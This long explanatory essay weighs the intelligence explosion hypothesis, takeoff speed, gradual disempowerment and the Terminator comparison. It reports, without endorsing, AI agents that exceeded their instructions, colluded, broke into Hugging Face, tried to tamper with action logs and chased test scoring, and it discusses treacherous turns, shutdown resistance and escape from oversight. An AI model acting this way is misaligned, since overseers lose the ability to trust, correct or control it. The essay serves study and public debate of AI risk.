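Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, a large part of modern training. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on this second stage, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss record in reply to Pachocki's. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher on capability (149 against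 127), largely because of reinforcement learning.

The loss of OpenAI's models broke from its earlier trend in 2026, while two composite measures of capability, ECI and MCI, did not. In a note of 5 December, researchers at METR suggested that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer written reasoning (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). That is still a hypothesis. For now, a sevenfold change in how fast the loss falls can't be read as a sevenfold change in how fast AI capability is growing.

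### What people inside the field expected

The assessment of Anthropic surprised many people who follow AI research closely. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more about six weeks earlier, when it released Claude Opus 5.5.

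These errors are a reason to take the speed-up seriously, because METR's staff were not trying to confirm what they already believed, but also a reason to distrust confident forecasts in either direction. The writer Benjamin Todd extends the trend in Anthropic's internal automation data and concludes that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Both results depend on the trend continuing through the parts of research that the models now do worst.

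The redactions also make it easier to understand why Field and colleagues, in their 2025 interviews, found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers. Company researchers had seen figures that the academics had not. A year later, even after these publications, academics still can't see most of the figures that METR found most useful.

### What would distinguish an explosion from a faster pace

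A lasting twofold speed-up would be remarkable, but an intelligence explosion requires the speed-up to keep growing. If progress stayed at twice the old rate through 2027 and 2028, those two years would bring four years' worth of progress at the old rate, compared with twelve if the pace rose to four times the old rate in 2027 and eight times in 2028. A single measurement in October 2026 is equally consistent with both paths.

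Even the staff's very high estimates of their productivity gains don't imply that the loop had become strong enough to sustain itself. In the staff polls, the reported gain rose from 4 times in March to 12 times in October. By dprkay's reading of METR's graph, AECI has been rising by about 29 points a year, so it would have gained about 17 points in those seven months. Tripling over 17 points is a gain of about 7% per point, well short of the 15% or so that Cunningham and colleagues thought necessary. This is weak evidence, because the two polls used different methods and neither is reliable.

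A second assessment at Anthropic, using the same index and baseline, would be more useful than another new measure. Only a large change would be clear evidence of acceleration, because METR's current range is already 1.3 to 3. A central estimate of 3 next year could mean that AI research had accelerated further, or that the first estimate was too low. An estimate of 5, without a matching increase in hiring or compute, would be hard to explain except by a strengthening feedback loop.

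Some warning signs would show up in daily work. Researchers at OpenAI might stop intervening in most longer tasks, and agents might start doing a large share of high-level planning. New generations of models might also arrive at increasingly short intervals, with each improving at least as much as the last. If the speed-up instead stayed near a factor of 2 for several generations while the models kept getting better, it would look much more like a one-time gain from a very good tool.

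## Does an AI catastrophe require a fast takeoff?

Much of the danger of an AI catastrophe comes from speed, but two well-known arguments for catastrophe describe AI that improves and spreads over years, with no sudden leap. If the speed-up at AI companies turns out to be a one-time gain, many people will conclude that the danger has passed, but they will be right only if it comes mainly from speed.

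### What speed adds

Chan and colleagues describe three ways an intelligence explosion would make advanced AI more dangerous. The simplest is that dangerous abilities would arrive before society was ready for them. Governments would have less time to agree to slow down or forgo a particular technology, and less time to build defences if they failed to agree.

Lost time would matter more in biology than in computer security. In computer security, attackers and defenders could both work at the speed of AI, so defence might keep up, although slow procedures inside organisations would still delay defenders. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine.

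An explosion would also weaken human oversight. Researchers who no longer do the work have fewer chances to spot problems and eventually lose the skill to recognise them. They could use AI systems to supervise others, but nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. Chan and colleagues point out that recent models have become harder to oversee. Weaker oversight would make it easier for a misaligned system to corrupt its successors, as Ord warns, or to escape and run on computers that its makers don't control.

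The third danger is that an intelligence explosion would erode checks on power. States, companies and branches of government can restrain one another only while none can vastly out-think the rest. A state with a modest lead in military research might turn it into a decisive strategic advantage, and rivals who saw this coming might attack first. A small group with secret access to the best systems could use them to win over key officials. In the longer run, someone who wanted to seize power would need fewer people's cooperation, because AI would do the work of soldiers and civil servants.

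A seizure of power, unlike a loss of oversight, doesn't require misaligned AI, since the systems might do exactly what their owners asked. It could produce a very durable dictatorship. That would be terrible, but it would not be an AI catastrophe in the sense used here, because some people would still be in control.

Chan and colleagues also give reasons why the effects might be milder. Experiments, supply chains and regulation could slow progress. AI could also become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it became superhuman in general, which would give people more time. AI might speed up safety research too, but this helps only if safety researchers can use the results before the next, more capable system arrives.

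### Where misalignment would come from

The speed of a takeoff doesn't explain why an AI would be misaligned. Suppose two companies build equally capable systems, one in two months and the other in ten years. Neither system will try to take over if both reliably do what people want, but both are dangerous if they have learned some other goal. The slower company has had many more chances to discover the problem.

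Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) traces the problem to the way developers train AI. Training searches through an enormous number of possible behaviors and keeps those that score well. Some systems will score well because they have the goal the developers intended, but others might do so because they seek influence and doing well in training helps them get it. Developers can't distinguish between these systems by their scores alone.

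Christiano didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. He was worried because influence is useful for many different goals, whereas the intended goal is a narrow target. He was somewhat reassured that training changes a system gradually, so it might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to behave well for other reasons. On balance, he thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He also thought it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

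These are judgements about training rather than measurements, and a sceptic can reasonably put the odds much lower. But the argument is the same whether a takeoff lasts six months or twenty years.

### How a slow takeoff could fail

Christiano wrote the essay because he thought catastrophe probably would not come from a powerful AI that surprised its creators and quickly overpowered everyone. He called a fast takeoff "a key risk factor", but added, "I'm scared even if we have several years." The essay's two stories are both set in a world that already uses AI widely.

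In the first story, AI makes people much better at achieving whatever they can measure. A police force, for example, can measure reported crime more easily than actual crime. At first, AI might reduce the number of reports by preventing crimes. As it gets better at lowering the number, it may find it easier to suppress complaints and hide failures. People notice and choose better measures, which works for a while. Eventually society becomes too complicated for them to correct without help from AI, which is also pursuing a measurable target.

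There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. People really do get richer for a time, and experts legitimately disagree about whether things are going well. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Christiano calls this kind of gradual failure "going out with a whimper".

In the second story, influence-seeking systems make themselves useful while people can still replace them, though occasionally one fails badly. For instance, an automated company might take its investors' money and disappear. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack disrupts many automated systems at once, when people can no longer manage without them. Systems that behaved well because it benefited them now have more to gain by keeping control of whatever survives. This might happen without any visible destruction. Military leaders might give an order and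 find that their automated forces ignore it.

A gradual takeoff can end in a sudden loss of control. AI's abilities may grow steadily for years while people become more dependent on it, and collapse comes only when they can no longer recover from a failure.

Christiano's two mechanisms don't depend on an intelligence explosion, but he expected something like one anyway. In replies to comments on the essay, he said that AI capable of causing a catastrophe would probably appear only shortly before explosive progress, so the period of lost control might seem quite brief to an onlooker. He also thought that people would more likely than not solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

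### Losing control without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control permanently even if AI never made a sudden leap and no AI system sought power. They think economies and governments serve people tolerably well today partly because people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy, but even more because institutions need people to function.

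In the United States, about 60% of economic output goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. Companies therefore need people as workers and customers. Governments need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse an order. If AI could do all this work more cheaply, institutions would have much less reason to look after people.

This process can happen without anyone intending harm, even while each AI system does exactly what its user asked. A company that insists on human decisions loses business to one that lets AI decide faster. Workers lose their wages and so matter less as customers. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. The companies use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which makes the process harder to reverse.

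In the mildest case, people might live comfortably but have almost no say in what happens. In the most extreme case, AI-run businesses could outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until people struggled to meet basic needs.

One proposed remedy is to tax AI and share the money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would make people depend on the state just as the state stopped depending on them. They compare the result to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments can be less responsive because they don't rely on ordinary taxpayers. The comparison gives their argument some support but doesn't settle the question. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so the need for tax revenue isn't the only thing that keeps a government responsive.

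Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would counteract it. People notice what is happening to their society, and they organise, protest and pass laws. They also react to what they expect. If enough customers believe that a sound bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. People who expected to lose their livelihoods to AI would probably act before it happened.

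Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of Jedlička's objection. They argue that people who resist will lose out to people who don't, and that any country that gives up the benefits of AI will become weaker than those that accept them. They explain how resistance could fail, but don't establish that it would. Jedlička's objection still makes a smooth loss of human power look less likely.

As an alternative, Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of superhuman AI could cause a sudden social rupture, possibly with major conflict, before any such AI existed. Such a conflict is also one of the shocks that Christiano thought might make many automated systems fail together.

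### Whether more time would be enough

People who are less worried about a gradual takeoff expect it to bring warnings, chances to fix mistakes, and competing AI systems that keep one another in check.

A failure is useful as a warning only if it is frightening enough to provoke a response but mild enough to survive. Christiano's essay suggests that such warnings might be rare. If companies are good at fixing small failures, there may be no medium-sized ones before one that is too large to recover from. Companies should still fix small failures, but in that case a long period without serious failures would be weak evidence of safety.

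Repairs can also seem to work when they haven't, because a system waiting to make Bostrom's treacherous turn will behave well in tests. Developers who discard every system that fails a test may be left with a mix of safe systems and unsafe ones that are good at passing. More time helps if researchers use it to learn how to tell the two apart, but running more tests of the same kind might not help much.

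Competition between AI companies could both reduce and increase the risk. If several companies had systems of similar ability, one misaligned system would find it harder to dominate, and the others might expose it. This is a strong objection to the story of a lone AI that seizes power, but systems that different companies trained in similar ways may share the same faults. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that competition would push people out of decisions. People could therefore lose control even if rival systems prevented any one AI from taking over.

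### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the source of the nickname "Skynet Day", shows how much people can learn from a warning. OpenAI had given about 1,200 AI agents computer-security exercises that each was supposed to do alone. Chan and colleagues write that the agents instead coordinated on a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

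These agents were taking a test, not designing their successors. So AI systems can exceed their instructions, cooperate when they are supposed to be separate, and try to cover their tracks without an intelligence explosion. The problem was not confined to OpenAI, since Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute also reported incidents from their own security tests that summer.

The incident is much weaker evidence that AI systems want to take over. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by learning how OpenAI was scoring the test. This is closer to Christiano's first story, in which AI pursues a measure too single-mindedly, than to his second, in which it seeks lasting influence. We also can't learn from the incident whether rival systems would keep one another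 in check, because all the agents belonged to one company.

Optimists can cite the response to the attack as an example of learning from a warning, since people discovered it, investigated it and published what they found. However, the investigation was narrow. Wijk and colleagues spent six days in total at OpenAI and concentrated on what the agents did and how they reasoned. Outsiders would need far more access to find out why training had produced such behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists METR's requirements, which include running the models, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar episodes. Ideally, researchers would also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed.

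Without that work, a company can strengthen the barriers around its agents but can't be sure it has fixed the cause. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents became more capable. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the three investigators called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That may be too pessimistic, but people could miss the next warning if later agents are better at concealing what they do.

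### Christiano's warning in 2026

Christiano has become much more worried about the near future. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would take off relatively gradually and that people would make it safe. In November, soon after joining OpenAI's board, he gave the Hinton Lectures. He began by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026).

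Christiano used "takeover" to mean that AI systems would pursue their own goals and make the important decisions on Earth. Anyone who wanted to stop them, including the president of the United States, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. If development continued as fast as possible, he put the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip". He hoped governments would slow development sharply, but thought the risk would remain exceptionally high even then.

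In his interview with Patel, Christiano put the risk of AI takeover over the next year at closer to 10% than 1%. He expected people to lose control at some point during a rapid intelligence explosion, so it would be a mistake to cite his estimate as a forecast of catastrophe without one. Because of this danger, he wants companies to pause work on better algorithms. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him as saying they should stop it "right now".

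Speed is only part of Christiano's concern. He also told Patel that no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. If he is right, researchers would still need to find a better approach, though slower progress would give them more time to do so.

Christiano's numbers are one expert's judgement, and he has changed his mind about timing before. They are still a good reason not to assume that someone who expects a gradual takeoff thinks AI is safe. In 2019 he was already frightened of a takeoff lasting several years, long before he began to warn that a takeover could happen within a year.

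### A worked example

The chance of catastrophe could depend a lot on whether there is an intelligence explosion. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that the chance of an explosion is 30%, and that the chance of catastrophe is 30% if it happens and 5% if it doesn't.

- Catastrophe with an explosion: 30% × 30% = 9%
- Catastrophe without an explosion: 70% × 5% = 3.5%
- Total: 12.5%

If new evidence ruled out an explosion, the risk would fall by more than half, to 5%. It would not fall to 3.5%, because a future without an explosion would then be certain instead of 70% likely. Few people would accept the remaining 5% risk from any other technology.

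The result depends heavily on the 5%. The next table changes that number and leaves the other two alone.

| Chance of catastrophe without an explosion | Total risk | Risk if an explosion is ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.7% | 1% |
| 5% | 12.5% | 5% |
| 20% | 23% | 20% |

Someone who believes the first row can fairly say that the case for catastrophe depends on the intelligence explosion, but the debate about an explosion matters much less to someone who believes the last row.

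The 30% chance of an explosion would have to be based on the returns to AI research, how much limited computing power and slow experiments hold back progress, and whether the recent speed-up keeps growing. Existing estimates of the returns are consistent with either an explosion or progress that slows down, so a reasonable person could choose a number well above or below 30%.

The chance of catastrophe after an intelligence explosion depends on how likely the AI systems are to be misaligned and how likely people are to fail to stop misaligned systems in time. If those probabilities were 50% and 60%, the chance of catastrophe would be 30%. Experiments on current models and incidents like the one at Hugging Face provide some evidence about misalignment. There is very little evidence about how well people would respond, because no intelligence explosion has happened.

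The 5% could come from the same 50% chance of misalignment combined with only a 10% chance that people fail to stop it, since they would have more time. Someone who accepts the argument of Kulveit and colleagues should then add something for the possibility that people lose control to perfectly obedient systems. The evidence for this would come mostly from history and politics, such as how governments treat citizens whose work they don't need. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 saw an additional 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction. He did not rule out an intelligence explosion, so his number can't simply replace the 5%.

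In this example, better alignment could reduce the risk more than learning that an explosion is impossible. If researchers reduced the chance of misalignment from 50% to 10%, the chance of catastrophe would be 6% with an explosion and 1% without one, or 2.5% overall. Better alignment would not, however, reduce the risk of a gradual loss of control to obedient AI.

Any such estimate also needs an end date. Gradual disempowerment might take decades, so a forecast that stops in 2035 could miss most of it. If there are too few chips for an intelligence explosion by 2030, one could still happen in 2040.

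Finally, preventing an explosion is different from learning that one is impossible. If governments stopped an explosion that would otherwise have happened, companies would still have very capable AI and would be strongly tempted to restart the process, so the remaining risk could be higher than 5%. It could also be lower, because governments able to enforce such a limit might handle the slower dangers better too.

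## Where the hypothesis and the Judgment Day story agree and differ

Judgment Day is a good deal more like a fast takeoff by one misaligned system than a gradual loss of control to obedient AI, which it doesn't resemble at all. The films are also accurate on at least one point that their critics call a mistake. The table compares the first two *Terminator* films with the intelligence explosion hypothesis. Where the hypothesis makes no claim, the last column gives the usual view among people who think an explosion could end in catastrophe.

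| Feature | Judgment Day story | Intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 29 August 1997, 2:14 a.m. | No fixed date; forecasters give ranges and revise them |
| Growth | "A geometric rate", meaning exponential | Faster than exponential in many models, until limits intervene |
| Self-awareness | The turning point | Not needed |
| Motive | To stop people switching it off | No claim; a misaligned AI would probably have the same motive |
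| Who | One military network | One system in older scenarios, very many copies in newer ones |
| Weapon | Nuclear missiles | No claim; researchers' own stories usually involve a virus |
| Robot soldiers | They hunt the survivors | Not needed |
| A war people can fight | Yes, and they are winning it | Probably not, against a superintelligence |
| Can people prevent it? | The films disagree | Most people in the debate think so, but not on how |

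### The date and the rate of learning

The Terminator can name the minute Skynet becomes self-aware because it comes from the future. Forecasters have no information from the future, and the *AI 2027* team has moved its dates both earlier and later. The date in the films also moves, to 2003 in the third and 2017 in the fifth, but only because the characters change the past.

Growth at "a geometric rate" has a constant doubling time, like money in a savings account with a fixed interest rate. In many models of an intelligence explosion, progress is faster than that because each doubling takes less time than the last. In Chan and colleagues' timetable, nine ever-shorter doublings make software 512 times as efficient in 17 months. If every doubling took as long as the first, the software would be only about 14 times as efficient after the same period.

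Skynet's progress is alarming because it becomes self-aware only 25 days after being switched on. Its ability would grow about 33-million-fold in that time if it doubled every day, but only about twelvefold if it doubled every week. The film gives no doubling time, so either is possible.

The film also leaves out AI systems doing AI research, the central part of the hypothesis. In Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias defends the comparison and describes Skynet as capable of self-improvement, but the dialogue he quotes mentions only learning. The nearest thing to recursive self-improvement in the film depends on time travel. Dyson copies his chip from a cyborg that Skynet sends back from the future, so Skynet's own product helps people build Skynet. Nothing in the film suggests that Skynet improves each time this loop repeats.

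### Self-awareness

Models of an intelligence explosion have variables for the number of researchers, the computers they use and the difficulty of finding new ideas, but none for consciousness. Anthropic defines full recursive self-improvement as an AI system's ability to design and develop its own successor autonomously. A program that isn't conscious could do that if it were good enough at research.

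Some arguments for catastrophe do require a kind of self-awareness. To plan a treacherous turn, an AI would have to know that it was an AI, that people were watching it, and that they could retrain it or switch it off. It could know all this without having feelings. Yaeger's explanation of Skynet, in which the computer works out its own place on its map of the world, describes this kind of knowledge. A real system could acquire it gradually, whereas Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 in the morning.

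### Why Skynet attacks

In a 2021 podcast with Yglesias, the journalist Kelsey Piper said that she didn't think AI risk looked much like *Terminator*. She complained that science fiction about robots with "a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on the subject. Yudkowsky said in 2018 that nobody sensible on his side of the argument expected computers to develop a spontaneous desire to hurt people. skluug, who quotes both, replies that Skynet doesn't hate people either. Viewers may be thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a machine gives an impassioned speech comparing humanity to a plague.

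The two films explain Skynet's attack differently. In the 1984 film, Skynet decides by itself that all people are a threat. In the 1991 film, its operators try to shut it down first. Yglesias finds this version more sympathetic to the machine, because the people really are a threat to it.

The 1991 version is close to an argument that AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence, which holds that systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. Suppose an AI's only goal is to keep a port running smoothly. It can't do that if the operators switch it off, so it has a reason to stop them even if it places no value on its own existence. The same reasoning applies to an AI whose goal is to cure malaria or win at chess.

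The argument shows only that the AI would have *a* reason to resist being switched off. Developers might manage to train a system that accepts shutdown, or the system might have other goals that matter more to it. Resisting shutdown is also much less extreme than exterminating humanity. To choose extermination, an AI would have to conclude that people would remain dangerous for as long as they lived, and that it could manage without them. In the first film, Skynet takes a microsecond to decide on extermination, and we never hear its reasoning.

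Yglesias also suggests that Skynet had instructions to eliminate threats and applied them to everybody. That would be a different failure, because a system with such a badly chosen goal might attack people even if they couldn't switch it off. The dialogue doesn't mention these instructions.

The film is more realistic about how Skynet gets its power. Congress gives Skynet control of nuclear missiles after Cyberdyne's computers fly bombers perfectly, but that record is poor evidence of how a more capable system will behave. Bostrom had the same worry about testing an AI while it is still weak.

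### One military computer or many agents

skluug calls the film "a fairly faithful depiction" of the fast takeoff that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had in mind, apart from its lack of superintelligence. The film has a single system that quickly becomes dangerous and attacks people as a means to an end. But an AI of the kind Bostrom feared would hide its abilities until nobody could stop it, whereas Skynet frightens its operators while they can still try to shut it down.

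*Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003) matches Bostrom's account better on this point. A virus spreads through the world's computers, and the military activates Skynet to fight it. The virus turns out to be Skynet, which by then runs on so many machines that it has no central core for the heroes to destroy.

This is also closer to what worried people in 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote about the swarm of OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He gave no calculation for this forecast.

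In their Associated Press report on "Skynet Day", Kellman and Bahr compared the break-in to the moment in *Jurassic Park* when the velociraptors learn to open a door. Some researchers felt the break-in vindicated years of warnings about an existential threat, while others thought it showed the need for stronger defensive engineering. The nickname fits in that AI agents attacked a target nobody had told them to attack, but it fits badly in most other ways, since the agents belonged to a company and killed nobody.

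Kellman and Bahr also found the film's vocabulary in debates about weapons. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum", in which machines can make and carry out life-or-death decisions before people have agreed on the rules. Israel's Lavender system rates people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants, though the Israeli military says its analysts examine the targets independently. These systems raise the film's question of how much of a decision to kill should be left to a machine. But they don't improve themselves, so a treaty banning autonomous weapons would barely reduce the risk of an intelligence explosion.

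### Missiles, robots and the war

The hypothesis doesn't imply a nuclear war. Researchers who write takeover stories usually choose a disease instead, as in *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book. That choice makes some sense because a nuclear war would wreck power stations, data centres and chip factories, which an AI would need until it could build its own. The films don't explain how Skynet keeps itself running after the missiles land.

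The robots are even less important. Yglesias points out that the AI risk in the films has nothing to do with Arnold Schwarzenegger's character and happens off screen, when Skynet launches the missiles. He criticises a BBC article for reassuring readers that AI was a long way from being able to control a body, since a computer can fire a missile without one. He is right, but people who mainly remember the robots may conclude that we would be safe if nobody built any. The Effective Altruism Forum post doesn't discuss this, which its author later called the most glaring hole in the argument.

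In the first film, the human resistance is close to winning by 2029. skluug calls the war "a broadly fair fight" in which the machines never do anything particularly clever, and suggests that there would be no film if people didn't stand a chance. Skynet's invention of time travel is an exception, but Skynet uses it only to send one assassin after Sarah Connor. Most researchers don't imagine a superintelligence making such limited use of so powerful a discovery.

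If an AI became far more intelligent than people, the film's most misleading feature would be the fair fight between humans and machines, and skluug accordingly says that the real risk would be "worse than Terminator". A smaller intelligence explosion that soon ran into limits might produce systems that people could still defeat. In Christiano's story about AI that pursues measurable targets, there may never be an enemy to fight.

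### The dispute over the comparison

Dylan Matthews rejected the comparison in a Vox article, *AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier*, which retold the two stories from Christiano's 2019 essay. skluug found two mistakes in the article. Matthews wrote as if the film's characters had built Skynet to slaughter people, and he took the "influence" that Christiano's AI systems seek to mean persuasion. Christiano had already explained that control of the military was a central example of such influence, and that his second story "really is more like Terminator". Matthews apparently replied beneath skluug's post and admitted he hadn't seen the film in a while.

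Other critics think the film makes people too afraid. Reason's *The Terminator*, a review in a special issue on AI, argues that the film's picture of AI is unrealistic and that murderous metal machines frighten people more than they should. It also quotes OpenAI head Sam Altman's complaint that in the company's early days "every article about us used the same Terminator photo".

Much of the disagreement is about how to describe the risk to strangers. Yglesias thinks an AI safety researcher who is asked whether the work is about something like the Terminator should answer "Basically!" and then explain that the worry isn't about androids with shotguns. skluug adds that a flat denial can backfire. If you say the danger is nothing like the film and then describe machines that might kill everyone, your listener will wonder what you are hiding.

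Neither of them cites a test of how audiences react. The best evidence given is a remark by Ord about asteroids, which skluug quotes. Work on asteroid defence won lasting support from both American parties around the time of the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*. But people had also just watched a comet hit Jupiter, so we can't tell how much the films contributed. Ord also wasn't optimistic about repeating the success with other risks.

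I think the defenders are right about Skynet's motive, and the critics are right that the film is a poor introduction to the subject as a whole. Someone who knew only the film would understand why a machine might resist being switched off, but wouldn't know that the argument for a sudden takeoff depends on AI doing AI research.

### Whether people can prevent it

At the end of *Terminator 2*, Sarah and John have destroyed Dyson's work, and Sarah looks ahead with hope to an unknown future. In the third film, John learns that they only delayed Judgment Day and concludes that nobody could ever have stopped it. In *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019), which ignores the third film, they do prevent Skynet, but someone builds a different AI, Legion, which starts its own war.

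Yglesias likes the third film's premise because of military competition rather than fate. He argues that Sarah's plan is naive because the American military competes with those of Russia and China, and blowing up one laboratory won't make any of them give up on AI. Such competition is hard to stop, but governments have sometimes limited it by agreement.

Many people building AI in 2026 describe their situation in similar terms. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", compared it to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and concluded that people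 must coordinate to slow the race down.

Anthropic says recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable", which is weaker than saying it is unlikely. The company describes three possible futures and doesn't expect the one in which AI progress stalls. It says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Verification is difficult because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

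In September Amodei called for companies to slow down, and the heads of some other large AI companies backed him, as Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Now that researchers can learn plenty from the models, he believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

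Amodei's follow-up essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is the clearest rejection of fate. He denies that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and says the right choices can make the risks very small. He proposes a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

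Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no safety incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

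The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, explains why the group wants a much longer delay. The group thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. It would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international deal.

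These proposals show that people close to the technology treat the outcome as a choice, though they could be wrong about how much control they have. A company that postpones its own training run can't make a rival do the same. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race ahead, Lifland and his colleagues would have the United States resume development, as slowly as it could without losing.

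## Does resemblance to a film count for or against the hypothesis?

Resemblance to a film can be evidence about the future of AI research, but it is weak evidence, and it adds little once you have looked at the reasons for the hypothesis. Some people stop listening when an intelligence explosion reminds them of Skynet, and others take the resemblance to mean that somebody warned us decades ago.

The hypothesis didn't come from the film, since Good published his argument nineteen years before *The Terminator*. But stories about murderous machines are older than his argument. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" in the early 1920s, the robots kill every human but one. A sceptic can therefore say that Good and Hollywood drew on the same old fear.

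### The case that it counts against the hypothesis

The best version of this argument is about religion more than films. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued that popular books by technologists such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil follow the pattern of Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. In both, the present world is badly flawed, a radical break is coming soon, and afterwards people will live in a perfected world with new bodies. God brings about the break and raises the dead in the ancient texts, while in the modern books accelerating technology brings it about and people move their minds into machines. Geraci also thought such promises helped win money and prestige for research.

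The intelligence explosion fits this pattern easily. Good's "last invention" ends one age and begins another, and people have predicted dates for the singularity. The film takes its subtitle from the Last Judgment. People have been telling stories of this shape for more than two thousand years, so a sceptic can explain the idea's appeal without supposing that it is true.

Predictions of this kind also have a terrible record. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return by March 1844, and then on 22 October of that year. The broadcaster Harold Camping announced that Judgment Day would fall on 21 May 2011, and when it didn't, he moved the date to October.

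Miller and Camping got their dates from scripture, so we can learn little about computers from their failures. Failed predictions by people with scientific training are a bigger problem for the hypothesis. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich compared population growth with the food supply and predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Far fewer did, partly because crop yields rose sharply. Ehrlich's mechanism was plausible and the population was growing fast, but he underestimated how strongly people would respond. Jedlička makes a similar criticism of scenarios in which people lose control to AI.

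The record of failure is a little less damning than it looks. Nobody would be alive to look back on a correct prediction of human extinction, so every such prediction on record would have failed whether the danger had been large or small. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) makes the general point that our survival so far is poor evidence that we were likely to survive, because only survivors can ask the question. This defence doesn't extend to predictions of an intelligence explosion, which should be judged like any other forecast, because people could live through an acceleration of AI research and write about it afterwards.

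Miller and Camping moved their dates later because the old ones had passed. The *AI 2027* forecasters moved theirs later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, and gave measurements as their main reason. This shows that their belief responds to something other than a date having passed. It doesn't prove that they are right, because excitement can also pull a date forward.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, warned against "thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way". He thought that some of the least sensible commentators had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024. In his view, they had used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and had called for extreme action without the evidence to justify it. In a footnote he rejected prophecies of salvation for much the same reasons.

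The essay offers sceptics little more than that. Amodei also writes that AI surpassing Nobel Prize winners in most fields might be only a year or two away, and that AI was already substantially speeding up Anthropic's work on its next models. He objects to a way of arguing, and especially to the belief that doom is inevitable. He adds that many people had thought soberly about the risks for years. He also opens the essay with a scene from the film *Contact*, so he evidently doesn't think a film disqualifies an argument.

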